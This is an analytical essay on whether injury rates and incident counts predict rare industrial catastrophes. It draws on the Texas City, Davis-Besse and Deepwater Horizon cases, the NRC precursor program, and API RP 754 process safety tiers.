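All of these studies concern workplace injuries and deaths. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008), in *Linking OII and RMP data*, instead asked whether injury rates were related to major chemical accidents. They had circulated a working paper in October 2007, nine months after the Baker Panel reported that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. Elliott and his colleagues remarked that some people agreed with such criticism and others believed that good safety management works for every kind of accident, but neither group seemed to have any factual analysis to support its view.

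American companies that store large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must report serious accidents with them to the Environmental Protection Agency. They report injuries to a different agency, OSHA, so the researchers had to match the two sets of records by name and address, which they did for 1,086 sites from 1996 to 2000. Chemical accidents had injured somebody at 95 of these sites, and had led to a death, environmental damage, an evacuation, an order to stay indoors or at least $100,000 in property damage at 53. Some sites may have been in both groups.

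Before any adjustment, the relationship was the opposite of what BP assumed. The 53 sites that had serious chemical accidents averaged 2.62 work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year, 24 percent below the average of 3.46 at the other sites.

This does not mean that injuries protect a plant from explosions. Poultry processors, for example, had high injury rates but comparatively small amounts of dangerous chemicals. Petrochemical plants had fewer injuries and much greater chemical hazards. The researchers needed to compare sites with similar hazards, so they gave each site a score:

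**total hazard = sum, over all listed chemicals, of log₂(largest quantity on site ÷ reporting threshold)**

The reporting threshold is lower for more dangerous chemicals. A site with four times the threshold quantity of one chemical scores 2, because 2² = 4. If it also has twice the threshold quantity of another chemical, it scores 1 more, for a total of 3. A site's score rises by one point if it doubles its stock of one chemical or adds a new chemical at twice the threshold.

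After Elliott and colleagues adjusted for this score, they found no statistically significant relationship between injury rates and either group of chemical accidents. Sites with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers per year, about three times the average, seemed more likely to have chemical accidents that hurt people, but this could have been due to chance. Separate analyses of food processors and chemical manufacturers showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant in either.

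The researchers found no support for the idea that a low injury rate is enough to indicate a low risk of chemical accidents. They found limited support for the idea that a site needs a low injury rate to have a low risk, which would make a high rate a bad sign even though a low rate is not necessarily a good one. If workers at a plant are constantly getting hurt, its managers may well be neglecting its pipes too.

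This is the most relevant study for Texas City, but it has weaknesses. Only 53 sites were in the group with the more serious consequences, and only about three of those had deaths, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Only 35 of the 1,086 sites were oil refineries. The hazard score covers how much of each chemical a site stores and how dangerous that chemical is, but not the pressure it is used at or the condition of the equipment. The study also compared injuries and chemical accidents in the same five years, so it did not test whether a low injury rate in one year predicts fewer accidents in later years.

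A chemical accident that injures a plant's own workers can count towards both the plant's injury rate and its record of chemical accidents. This source of error would have made a relationship between the two easier to find, but the researchers found no clear link.

### Why the results can all be true

The studies look less contradictory when one compares what each of them measured.

| Study | What the researchers counted | What they compared it with | Relevance to Texas City |
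|---|---|---|---|
| Yorio and Moore | Injuries and dangerous events at mines | A death at the same mine in the next year | Indirect |
| Hallowell and colleagues | Recordable injuries at construction companies | Deaths at those companies | Personal safety only |
| ASSP | Causes of cases with SIF potential | Causes of cases without it | Personal safety only |
| Bayona and colleagues | Past injuries and protection from high-energy hazards | Serious injuries and deaths | Mainly personal safety |
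| Elliott and colleagues | Injuries and illnesses at sites with dangerous chemicals | Serious chemical accidents | Direct |

The results differ partly because some researchers combined many hazards and others studied them separately. Rockfalls predict deaths in mines at least partly because falling rock kills miners. Most of a construction company's recordable injuries, such as cuts, sprains and twisted ankles, come from hazards that seldom kill anyone. The few from lethal hazards barely affect the total. Both groups could therefore be right about their own data, and a construction company that counted only dropped loads and falls from height might get a result more like the one from mining.

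Even if minor injuries perfectly predicted deaths at work, a refinery manager could not learn much from them about the risk of explosions, because most deaths at work come from personal hazards.

Krause lists Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and Upper Big Branch among accidents that followed years of low or improving injury rates. These examples are good evidence that a low injury rate does not rule out a catastrophe, but they were not part of the project's data. According to ASSP, the researchers intentionally left out fires, explosions and process accidents with several deaths because they thought including them might distort the results for accidents that kill one person. Krause's list also omits companies that had equally low injury rates and no disaster, so one cannot use it to estimate how well injury rates predict disasters.

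Elliott and colleagues found that sites with greater chemical hazards tended to have lower injury rates, and suggested that hazardous processes often need more machinery and expose fewer workers. A refinery like BP's could therefore look safe against the industry average partly because of the type of plant it was. Comparing the refinery's rate with its own earlier rates would be better, since the type of plant stays the same. But the researchers compared different sites rather than following each one over time, so they did not test exactly the inference that BP made. They tested the broader assumption behind it, that good everyday safety goes with fewer major accidents, and found only weak evidence for it.

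None of these studies tested whether small leaks and fires at a refinery predict large ones there. The mining data and Bellamy's triangles make such a link plausible, because in both the useful comparison was between small and large events involving the same hazard.

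## How much can an incident count say about a rare catastrophe?

A refinery that has gone 20 years without an explosion may be well run, or much of its record may be due to luck. Injuries are easier to count, but even a precise injury rate doesn't measure the risk of an explosion. To estimate that risk, managers need to know which events could lead to an explosion and how well the barriers against them work.

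### Twenty years without an explosion

As an illustration, suppose that explosions at this refinery happen at random, at a constant average rate of 0.15 a year. That is one every six or seven years, or three in an average 20-year period. Even so, about 5 percent of 20-year periods would pass without any explosion (the exact figure is e⁻³, or 0.0498). At a higher rate, a clean record would be less likely still. The refinery's managers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is no higher than:

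3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 explosions a year

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for trials as well as years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe because none of their patients has had a certain complication. If 300 patients have had the operation without that complication, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 300, or 1 percent.

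A single refinery cannot run long enough to rule out a rare disaster in this way. It would have to operate for 3,000 years without an explosion to show that its explosion rate is below 1 in 1,000 a year. An oil company could instead combine 20-year records from 150 refineries, but that would give only their average rate, and one badly run refinery could be much more dangerous than the average.

The rule also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for a plant whose pipes corrode and whose owners cut maintenance. Suppose the rate is 0.01 a year for 19 years and then jumps to 0.5. The refinery still has a 50 percent chance of completing 20 years without an explosion. If it does, its managers will calculate an upper limit of 0.15, less than a third of the current rate.

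Treating 0.15 as the best estimate would be just as wrong. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information. For example, if similar refineries have had one explosion in 100 years of operation, the managers could add their own 20 years without one and estimate one explosion in 120 years, or about 0.008 a year. This is far below 0.15, but it depends on the other refineries really being similar.

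### The margin of error in an injury rate

Even for injuries, which happen much more often, the margin of error at one site is wide. The 500-worker site from the first section had four recordable injuries in 1,000,000 hours, a rate of 0.8 with a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 2.0.

The interval is based on the long-run averages that could plausibly produce four injuries in a year. If the average were 1.09 injuries a year, the site would have four or more in only 2.5 percent of years. If it were 10.24, the site would have four or fewer in only 2.5 percent of years. Each injury adds 0.2 to the rate, so these averages correspond to rates of about 0.2 and 2.0.

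Suppose the site has two injuries the following year, down from four. The managers can report that they have halved the rate. But if nothing had changed and the six injuries had fallen into the two years at random, the second year would have had two or fewer about one time in three. A company with 100 injuries in 25,000,000 hours has the same rate as the site's first-year rate of 0.8, but with a much narrower interval, about 0.65 to 0.97.

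### Weighting events by danger

To get from a count of events to the risk of a catastrophe, one has to ask how likely each type of event is to turn into one:

**expected catastrophes = sum, over all event types, of (number of events × chance that each one escalates)**

In this invented example, a company has 1,000 hand injuries a year, none of which can turn into a catastrophe. It also has 10 overfilled towers, like the one that started the Texas City explosion, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. The next year, hand injuries halve and overfills double.

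| | Hand injuries | Tower overfills | All incidents | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 1,000 × 0 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 |
| Second year | 500 | 20 | 520 | 500 × 0 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 |

The total falls by almost half while the risk doubles. Collecting more data would not help, because the total is already accurate, but most of the events in it are irrelevant to that risk.

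Totals and severity can also diverge in the opposite direction. Carrier Management (2026) reports figures from Lytx, a company that supplies monitoring systems for commercial vehicles. The overall collision rate rose by 4 percent in 2025, but severe crashes per mile fell by 4 percent and moderately severe ones by 41 percent. The increase came from minor collisions and from the least serious category, which rose by 16 percent. Somebody who saw only the total would have thought that the roads were getting more dangerous. (These are a vendor's own figures, and better detection of light bumps might explain some of the increase.)

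Finding the weights is the hard part, because a company that has never had a catastrophe cannot observe how often an overfill causes one. But it can estimate how often each barrier fails.

### Barrier arithmetic

Suppose a plant has ten overfills a year and three barriers that could stop an overfill from becoming a catastrophe. Each barrier fails one time in ten, independently of the others. In this illustration, the expected number of catastrophes is:

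10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year

That is one per century. Now suppose that managers neglect the barriers until each fails half the time:

10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 a year

The number of overfills is still ten, but the risk is 125 times as high, because each of the three barriers is five times as likely to fail and those increases multiply.

The managers could notice this before a catastrophe if they recorded how many barriers failed at each overfill. Two or more barriers fail together about once every three or four years when they are in good order, and about five times a year after the neglect.

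Tests can provide an estimate of each barrier's failure rate, but combining the estimates is tricky. If each of three barriers has passed 100 tests in a row, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3 percent on each failure rate. Multiplying the three limits gives a result much more pessimistic than the 95 percent label suggests, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If all three barriers failed 3 percent of the time, they would have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of passing all 300 tests.

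Assuming that barriers fail independently can, by contrast, make a plant look far safer than it is. A common-cause failure, such as a power cut that stops a gauge, an alarm and an automatic valve together, breaks this assumption. Suppose the plant with good barriers also has a shared fault that disables all three in 1 percent of overfills. The expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.01 to about 0.11 a year. But tests of any single barrier would barely reveal the problem, because each barrier's failure rate rises only from 10 to 10.9 percent. A fourth barrier that depended on the same power supply would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault.

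*Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005), a paper for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists a real fault of this kind at the Point Beach nuclear plant. A single design flaw could have disabled all the backup pumps for supplying cooling water to the plant's two reactors. The flaw had existed since the plant was built, but nobody discovered it until 2001.

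### How the NRC weights precursors

The Point Beach flaw was a precursor, an event or condition that completes part of the path to a specific catastrophe. Here the catastrophe is severe damage to a reactor's core after its cooling fails. The NRC has calculated the danger of precursors since 1979, when it set up the Accident Sequence Precursor program shortly after the Three Mile Island accident.

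Operators of nuclear plants must report certain failures and unusual events to the NRC. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) explains that analysts select the reports that might matter and compare them with an event tree. This diagram starts with an event such as the loss of outside electricity and branches at each safety system, according to whether it works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path to core damage gives the chance of reaching it that way. The program began with two standard sets of trees for the whole industry and had 75 models of specific plants by 1994.

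The analysts calculate one of two figures. If something has set an accident in motion, they calculate how likely it was to end in core damage. At the plant with three barriers, an overfill has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe when all three are in good order, but a 1 in 100 chance if one is already broken. If analysts find only a broken safety system, they calculate how much it raised the risk while it was broken. A barrier that is out of order for a year raises the plant's expected number of catastrophes that year from 0.01 to 0.1, whether or not anything happens.

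The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page gives the thresholds in this table. (The lowest one is higher for some events that set an accident in motion.)

| Category | Minimum probability of core damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | 1 in 1,000,000 | Loss of outside power at South Texas 1 in 2024: 4 in 1,000,000 |
| Important precursor | 1 in 10,000 | Faulty pump design at Point Beach: 7 in 10,000 |
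| Significant precursor | 1 in 1,000 | Damage at Davis-Besse, found in 2002: 6 in 1,000 |

In February 2002, the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio shut down for refuelling and an inspection of the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. According to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), the inspectors found three nozzles leaking through cracks, and one came loose during repairs. Corrosion had made a cavity in the steel lid. NRC investigators found that in one place only the stainless steel lining was left, about 9.5 millimetres thick. The lining was meant to resist corrosion, not to hold in the pressure, and if it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water.

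The equipment that the plant would have needed next also had faults. Debris could have clogged the sump from which pumps recirculate water, and the high-pressure injection pumps had a design flaw. The analysts estimated that all of these faults together had a 6 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core in the year before the discovery. No accident occurred, so the plant's injury rate would not have reflected the danger.

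A simple count of precursors would also have been misleading, because it would have made fiscal year 2002 look like a good year even though it included Davis-Besse. Reyes lists 14 precursors for that year, compared with 22 in both the year before and the year after.

More recent figures show a similar concentration of risk. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) says analysts went through 165 event reports from 2024, examined 24 closely and found nine precursors, plus a tenth from an inspection. From 2015 to 2024 they identified 74 precursors. Two of these, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. The average risk of those two was about 67 times the average of the other 72.

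Precursors also let analysts estimate risk when there are hardly any accidents. Sattison reports that the events of 1980 and 1981 led to an estimate of 1.6 cases of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. To establish a rate that low with the rule of three, 100 reactors would have to run for almost 190 years without an accident. The estimate for 1969 to 1979, made with the same method, was about 14 times as high, yet the number of precursors had not fallen. Sattison calls the yearly numbers about the same, although his totals work out at 15 a year in the earlier period and 29 in the later one. He attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures.

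### What the models leave out

The program's results depend on a model of how an accident would unfold. Reyes found that about 26 percent of the precursors from 1993 to 2004 started or developed in ways that the affected plant's own risk model did not explicitly include. Analysts could still rate these events afterward, but they could not have used the model to get their probability beforehand. The NRC described the type of damage at Davis-Besse as unforeseen in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

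The models are still useful. Sattison argues that a noteworthy event with no place in the model suggests that the model may be inadequate and shows analysts where to improve it. But they can only learn this from an event that somebody notices and reports. A path to disaster that has produced no warning so far gets a weight of zero, the same as a cut finger.

The analysts also cannot assess every event. In 1990 they identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or that they had too little information about. By 1997, after years of work on the models, there were no events in the second group. An industry that is just starting to study its accidents is likely to be closer to where the analysts were in 1990.

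Weighting does not solve the problem of small numbers either. Hunter found no significant trend in the total risk from precursors over the decade to 2024, and took the flat or falling trends as a sign that plants were managing risk effectively. That may be true, but most of the total came from two events, and the 95 percent confidence interval for a count of two is about 0.2 to 7. A significance test based on so few important events could easily miss a doubling of the risk.

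### How rewards change the count

The calculations so far rest on the assumption that people report what happens. People have less reason to report injuries when a bonus depends on the count. If a crew loses a prize whenever one of its members has a recordable injury, a worker with a cut may hide it, and his colleagues may encourage him to. Suppose a site has ten injuries every year, and workers report eight before the prize starts and four afterwards. The recorded rate halves, although just as many people are getting hurt.

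Managers can also improve the figures by changing how they classify an injury. Suppose a worker with a bad back would normally stay at home for a week, but his employer gives him a desk job instead, so his injury no longer counts as a lost-time injury. At the site with four recordable injuries, one of them lost-time, this would reduce the lost-time rate from 0.2 to zero and leave the recordable rate at 0.8. Light work may well be good for him, but it doesn't make the workplace safer.

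Counts can change when the counting rules change, even without any reward or dishonesty. The NRC measured this effect in its precursor program, which around 2000 began to examine faults it had previously screened out, including some involving fire and flooding. Reyes reports that the wider scope added 23 precursors to the count for 1997 to 2004. The old rules would have left those faults out of the statistics without making them any less dangerous.

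A rising count can be good news because it may mean that people are reporting more of the incidents that happen. This is especially true of near misses, which workers can easily keep to themselves. Suppose a plant has 100 near misses in a year and workers report 10 of them. Its managers then stop blaming people who speak up and use the reports to fix problems. The next year there are only 50 near misses, but workers report 30. A manager with a target for fewer reports would have missed it, and could have met it by making workers afraid to report.

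The NRC's count of precursors also rose when its analysts looked harder for faults. Half of the precursors from 1997 to 2004 that involved faulty equipment or other degraded conditions had begun before 1997. But discovering these faults also meant that engineers could repair them.

More reports can also mean that things are getting worse. The US Department of Energy's *OES ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026) records a fall in event reports from 1,059 to 917 in the last year it covers. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop if the events were independent. But the review warns readers to consider changes in the workforce, the amount of work and reporting practices before they interpret a trend, and a confidence interval, which allows only for chance, does not account for these changes.

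Making events hard to hide can make a count more reliable. The NRC permanently stations inspectors at every nuclear plant and imposes severe penalties for failing to report, and Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". Most employers couldn't check on cuts and bruises this closely, but they could check on a short list of dangerous events, such as overfills and failed alarms.

The severity of the additional reports can also help explain a rising count. If the count is rising because people report more, most of the additional reports should concern minor events, because serious ones were already harder to ignore. From 1993 to 2004, the NRC recorded more precursors in its lowest risk category but fewer with a probability of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Reyes attributed most of the increase in the lowest category to the wider scope of the analysis. He also said that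 the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States accounted for three of the additional precursors.

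## What did industry count instead, and did it help?

After Texas City, the Baker Panel told BP to measure process safety directly. In Recommendation 7, the panel asked for an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators for BP's American refineries and referred the company to guidance the British regulator had already published. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) wanted a standard for such indicators across the whole industry. It called on the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's national trade association, and the United Steelworkers, the main union for refinery workers, to write one together. Companies would publish some of the indicators nationwide and use others inside individual plants.

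The industry now has such indicators, and American refineries have reported figures for them since 2011. It is much harder to tell whether they have prevented any accidents.

### Two indicators for each barrier

The British guidance was *Developing process safety indicators*, often known as HSG254. The Health and Safety Executive wrote it with the Chemical Industries Association, as part of work that began after the accidents at BP's Grangemouth complex. It uses "dual assurance", in which a site chooses one lagging indicator and one or two leading ones for each important barrier.

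Managers first list what could go wrong, such as a corroded tank leaking, and the barriers that should prevent it. They then write down what success would look like for each barrier, and only after that do they choose what to count. The guide applies this to a chemical storage site with 160 large tanks. Three of the barriers come out like this:

| Barrier | Lagging indicator | Leading indicators |
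|---|---|---|
| Inspection and maintenance | Leaks caused by failed hoses, pumps, valves, pipes or tanks | Share of safety-critical equipment that works properly when inspected; share of repairs finished on time |
| Staff competence | Transfers of chemicals that go wrong because staff lack knowledge or experience | Share of staff doing transfers who have the required competence |
| Operating procedures | Transfers that go wrong because the instructions are wrong or unclear | Share of procedures reviewed on time |

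The regulator rejected the share of inspections done on schedule, a popular indicator, because the share of equipment that works when inspected is closer to the outcome that matters. It also rejected a count of fires started by faulty electrical equipment, because such fires should be too rare for the count to be useful.

Each leading indicator has a tolerance, the point at which senior managers want to hear about a problem. They might want to know about any overdue repair to safety-critical equipment, or only when more than 5 percent of repairs are overdue. The management team sets this limit, not the person responsible for the work, who might prefer a generous one. A company with several plants can also turn the whole site's indicator red when one plant's indicator is red, so that good results at one plant don't hide bad results at another.

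The guide's advice is less convincing when the two kinds of indicator disagree. If the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is satisfactory, the regulator thinks managers probably chose leading indicators too far removed from the critical control. But suppose a third of the high-level alarms at the storage site fail their tests, and no tank has overflowed this year. The operators may have stopped the pumps in time. Managers who followed the advice might change the indicator when they should be repairing the alarms. The advice is safer for failures that happen often, because a good result is then less likely to be luck.

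### The four tiers of RP 754

API published its Recommended Practice 754, or RP 754, in April 2010. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a review that the CSB issued in March 2025, traces the standard partly to a 2007 book on process safety measures by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineers' organisation. RP 754 sorts events and measurements into four tiers:

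| Tier | What belongs in it | Example | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with the greatest consequences | A leak that leads to a death or a large fire | Yes |
| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | A smaller leak that hurts nobody | Yes |
| 3 | Challenges to a safety system | Pressure goes over its limit and a relief valve opens | No, internal use |
| 4 | Performance of barriers and management systems | Share of inspections done on time | No, internal use |

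At Texas City, liquid overfilled a tower and three emergency relief valves opened. If the liquid had gone somewhere safe, that would have been a Tier 3 event. Instead it overflowed from a drum open to the air, then exploded, which made it a Tier 1 event.

The first edition put a fire or explosion in Tier 1 if it caused $25,000 of direct damage. API raised this threshold to $100,000 in 2016, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. In testimony to the CSB on API's behalf, Keim said an event also qualifies if it harms people, affects the community or releases more than a set quantity of material, which depends on how harmful the material is. Even a release of something neither toxic nor flammable counts if it has one of these results.

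Keim explained that companies compare sites of different sizes by calculating process safety events per 200,000 hours worked, as they do for recordable injuries. Hours worked are a natural base for cuts and falls, because every extra worker is another person who can get hurt, but they are less natural for leaks, since a pipe doesn't corrode faster when more people work near it. According to API, American refineries reported 102 Tier 1 events in 2019 and 85 in 2020, but the rate hardly changed, from 0.0608 to 0.0612, because they also worked about 17 percent fewer hours. Counting events per refinery would have made 2020 look like a much better year. Using hours still has some merit, because contractors often work during start-ups and shutdowns, which the CSB regards as high-risk periods.

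### Is this Heinrich's triangle again?

API draws the four tiers as a pyramid, with Tier 1 at the top. It looks like the accident triangle, and some of the reasoning is similar, since companies are supposed to learn from Tier 2 events to prevent Tier 1 events.

But RP 754 avoids the worst mistake that people made with Heinrich's triangle. The events in its top three tiers all involve hazardous processes, and often the same equipment. A relief valve that opens, a small leak and a large explosion can be stages of one accident, and the later stages don't happen if a barrier works. RP 754 counts injuries only if a loss of containment caused them. Heinrich's defenders proposed a similar rule, that only accidents of the same kind should be compared.

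Process safety events are still quite a mixed group. Steam that burns a worker and petrol that overflows from a tank can both be in Tier 1, but fixing steam pipes doesn't prevent overflows. A company could therefore reduce its total by preventing the more common and less dangerous leaks, as the warehouse did by buying safer knives. The 2021 edition partly addresses this by requiring companies to weight events by severity. This helps distinguish a bad leak from a minor one, but it rates an event's actual consequences, which may be much less severe than its potential ones.

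API's figures don't support a fixed ratio between the tiers. Each year from 2011 to 2025, there were between two and just over three Tier 2 events for every Tier 1 event. In 2015 the Tier 1 rate rose by 22 percent while the Tier 2 rate fell by 11 percent. Over the whole period both rates fell by about a third, by API's measure. This could be because large and small leaks have some causes in common, but better reporting rules or the closure of old plants could have the same effect.

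The more useful question is whether refineries with more Tier 3 events and worse Tier 4 results go on to have more Tier 1 events. Companies can check this with their own records, but outsiders can't because the public figures cover only Tiers 1 and 2.

### Objections to the standard

The CSB praised RP 754 for including contractors and for requiring companies to publish Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. But it thought there would be too few of these events to judge a single site, and perhaps too few to judge most companies, and it complained that the standard did not address statistical validity at all.

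The later figures show that the CSB was right about single sites. In 2025, 92 refineries reported 77 Tier 1 events, an average of 0.84 each. If every refinery were equally safe and the events happened at random, about 43 percent of the refineries would have had none that year. A refinery twice as dangerous as the average would still have no Tier 1 events in about one year in five.

API could reply that the rate isn't meant to be used alone for this. In its presentation on the standard, API asks for indicators to be statistically valid at one or more of the industry, company and facility levels, so a measure that works only for the whole industry would qualify. A site can also combine tiers and years. Over five years at the 2025 rates, an average refinery would have about 14 Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, and one with twice the risk about 28, a difference managers could notice. But five years is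 a long time to wait for evidence that a refinery is dangerous. Earlier warning requires Tiers 3 and 4, and the CSB objected that API had not standardised those indicators, which makes sites hard to compare.

The steelworkers' union had a different complaint. It left the committee that drafted the standard because it considered the membership unbalanced, according to ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators*. An industry that writes its own measures has an interest in choosing ones that make it look good. The CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2023 23* records that the union took part in 10 of the 11 meetings and conference calls before it withdrew, and treats this as enough to satisfy the recommendation. But attendance doesn't show that the union had much influence on the standard. In a CSB news release, *Board Concludes American Petroleum Institute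 Has Made Acceptable Progress on Recommendation*, the board's chairperson also asked for stronger leading indicators and wider input.

Any threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below it. If a fire does $110,000 of damage, a manager whose bonus depends on Tier 1 events might look for a repair estimate of $95,000, which would move the fire to Tier 2. This is harder if the fire hurt somebody, or if instruments recorded how much material escaped. Publishing Tier 2 as well limits the benefit, because the fire still appears in the figures. Tier 3 events, like near misses, are easier to hide, which is a good reason not to tie bonuses to low counts of them.

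### Deepwater Horizon

In the month that API published RP 754, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean. Visiting executives were on the rig, partly to celebrate its excellent recordable injury rate, according to the CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The disaster is some evidence of what BP had changed in the five years since Texas City, though it was not a test of the new standard, which was for refineries and petrochemical plants.

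BP had started to count process failures. Its internal figures for the Gulf of Mexico in 2009 included 26 losses of containment and 11 releases of flammable gas at its own operations. They also listed three leading indicators: overdue inspections and tests, completed assessments of major accident risks, and completed actions from those assessments. BP reported no numbers for any of the three.

BP's list also left out kicks, which are unwanted flows of oil, gas or water from the rock into a well. Several Transocean rigs working for BP had had them. A kick can turn into a blowout if the crew doesn't notice and control it, so kicks are the obvious precursor to count on a drilling rig, much as overfilled towers are at a refinery. A general count of leaks is a poor substitute, because a rig can have very few leaks on deck while its crew is slow to notice kicks.

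BP's goals for individual employees were narrower still. The CSB found that the performance plans of people connected with the well included injury rates as goals but left out several process measures that BP was already collecting. The vice president in charge of drilling said that his plan had cost targets but no process safety goals.

Transocean already had leading indicators. It required everyone on the rig to submit a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour, and it counted the cards. Crew members told investigators that they wrote unnecessary ones to meet the quota, and some held back because they feared that a colleague would be punished. People could also easily see missing safety glasses but not a faulty barrier deep in a well. About eight months before the blowout, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to colleagues that he was "not convinced at all that we have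 the right leading indicators".

Safety made up 20 percent of senior managers' bonuses at Transocean in 2009, and financial results made up 70 percent. The company calculated the safety part from its recordable injury rate, the potential severity of its incidents and the number of dangerous dropped objects. For 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, its safety metrics produced a payout of 115 percent of target. Its compensation committee reduced this to 67.4 percent because of the deaths. After a public outcry over the company's claim that 2010 had been its "best year in safety", the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

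An invented company shows how the formula could produce such a result. Suppose it has 20,000 full-time workers, who work 40 million hours in a year. If 11 of them die in an explosion and each death counts as one recordable case, the injury rate rises by:

(11 × 200,000) ÷ 40,000,000 = 0.055

With a rate of around 0.8, the company could make up for this by having 11 fewer sprains and cuts.

Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012) reported that CSB investigators believed a robust system of process safety indicators might have revealed many of the management failings before the blowout. That is plausible, especially for a count of kicks, but nobody can test it. Investigators who know how an accident happened can easily pick the indicator that would have warned of it. The managers would also have had to act on the warning while under pressure to cut costs.

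Eighteen days before the blowout, an explosion at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killed seven workers. The refinery had won a national safety award a few weeks earlier. The trade association that gave the award, now called American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), had relied on injury and illness records. It later began to consider process safety data under RP 754 as well. This is an improvement, because a refinery with frequent serious leaks should no longer win on its injury rate alone.

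The offshore industry also adopted the four tiers, but it did not always separate personal safety from process safety. The Center for Offshore Safety, which the industry set up in 2011, has a top category that includes losses of well control and Tier 1 releases, but also any event in which somebody dies. A fatal crane accident therefore goes into the same total as a blowout. The total is useful for counting the most serious incidents, but less useful for judging whether blowouts are becoming more likely.

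Process accidents still cause many of the deaths in oil and gas production. Worldwide industry figures for 2024 include 32 deaths, and explosions, fires and burns caused 41 percent of them, according to JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips*. That is about 13 people, so one large accident could change the percentage greatly.

### Did refineries have fewer serious leaks?

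The longest public record under RP 754 covers American refineries. API warns that changes from one year to the next are unreliable because the events are rare, and recommends five-year averages. Its data happen to divide into three periods of five years:

| Period | Tier 1 events per 200,000 hours | Tier 2 events per 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 0.0882 | 0.2215 |
| 2016–2020 | 0.0606 | 0.1624 |
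| 2021–2025 | 0.0655 | 0.1605 |

Both rates fell by more than a quarter between the first two periods and have hardly changed since. The first fall is much too large to be chance, if the events are independent. The small rise in Tier 1 afterwards could easily be chance. API says the averages have plateaued. The rate for 2025 alone was 0.0574, one of the lowest on record, but with only 77 events its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.045 to 0.072, which includes the rates for most of the previous ten years.

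Other summaries of the data make the progress look greater. API reports that its averages have fallen by 33 percent for Tier 1 and 34 percent for Tier 2 since 2012, but its starting figure is an average of only two years, one of which is 2011, the worst in the series. In AFPM's *Health & Safety*, the other trade association claims that Tier 1 rates have halved over the last decade. The refinery rate did halve between 2011 and 2020. From 2015 to 2025 it fell by 40 percent, and 2015 was an unusually bad year. (AFPM's claim also covers petrochemical plants, so the two may not be counting the same events.)

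The higher damage threshold could explain part of the fall, but not all of it. API introduced it in 2016, just as the rates dropped, and fires that caused between $25,000 and $100,000 of damage no longer counted as Tier 1 because of the damage alone. If those fires had simply moved to Tier 2, the combined rate for the two tiers would have stayed the same, but it fell by 28 percent. The 2016 edition changed some other criteria too, so the definitions may still account for some of the improvement.

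Even if leaks did fall, that doesn't show that counting them was the cause. The figures begin in 2011, after API published the standard, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with. There is also no group of similar refineries that didn't use the standard. After Texas City, companies moved temporary buildings away from dangerous equipment, replaced vents that released flammable material into the air, and limited working hours to reduce fatigue. These changes all happened over roughly the same years, and while some would reduce leaks or fires, others would only reduce the number of people hurt. The figures might understate the improvement if refineries have become better at finding and reporting leaks.

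A better test would follow individual refineries as they adopted Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators at different times, and check whether each had fewer Tier 1 events afterwards. Because refineries average less than one Tier 1 event a year, researchers would need many refineries and several years of data. The method would not work for disasters on the scale of Texas City, which are far too rare.

### Toledo and the CSB's review

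In September 2022, a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, caused a fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. By then BP had had 15 years to act on the Baker Panel's advice. In its investigation report, the CSB called Texas City an accident that everyone in the chemical industry should know, and urged companies to learn from past incidents so that failures such as overflowing vessels do not recur.

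A fatal fire of this kind counts as a Tier 1 event, but it has little effect on the industry's rate. Refineries reported 92 Tier 1 events for 2022, and the rate was 11 percent lower than in 2021. Neither one accident nor a year without one shows whether BP's indicators worked. To judge them, we would need to know the refinery's Tier 3 and Tier 4 figures from before the fire, and whether managers responded to them.

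The CSB's 2025 review is more positive about the industry as a whole. It reports that 25 of the 26 recommendations from the Texas City investigation have been successfully closed, including the one that led to RP 754, and lists standards for process safety indicators among the improvements. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) quotes a statement by the CSB's chairperson, Steve Owens, who credited the investigation with important improvements in practice but said that "more still needs to be done".

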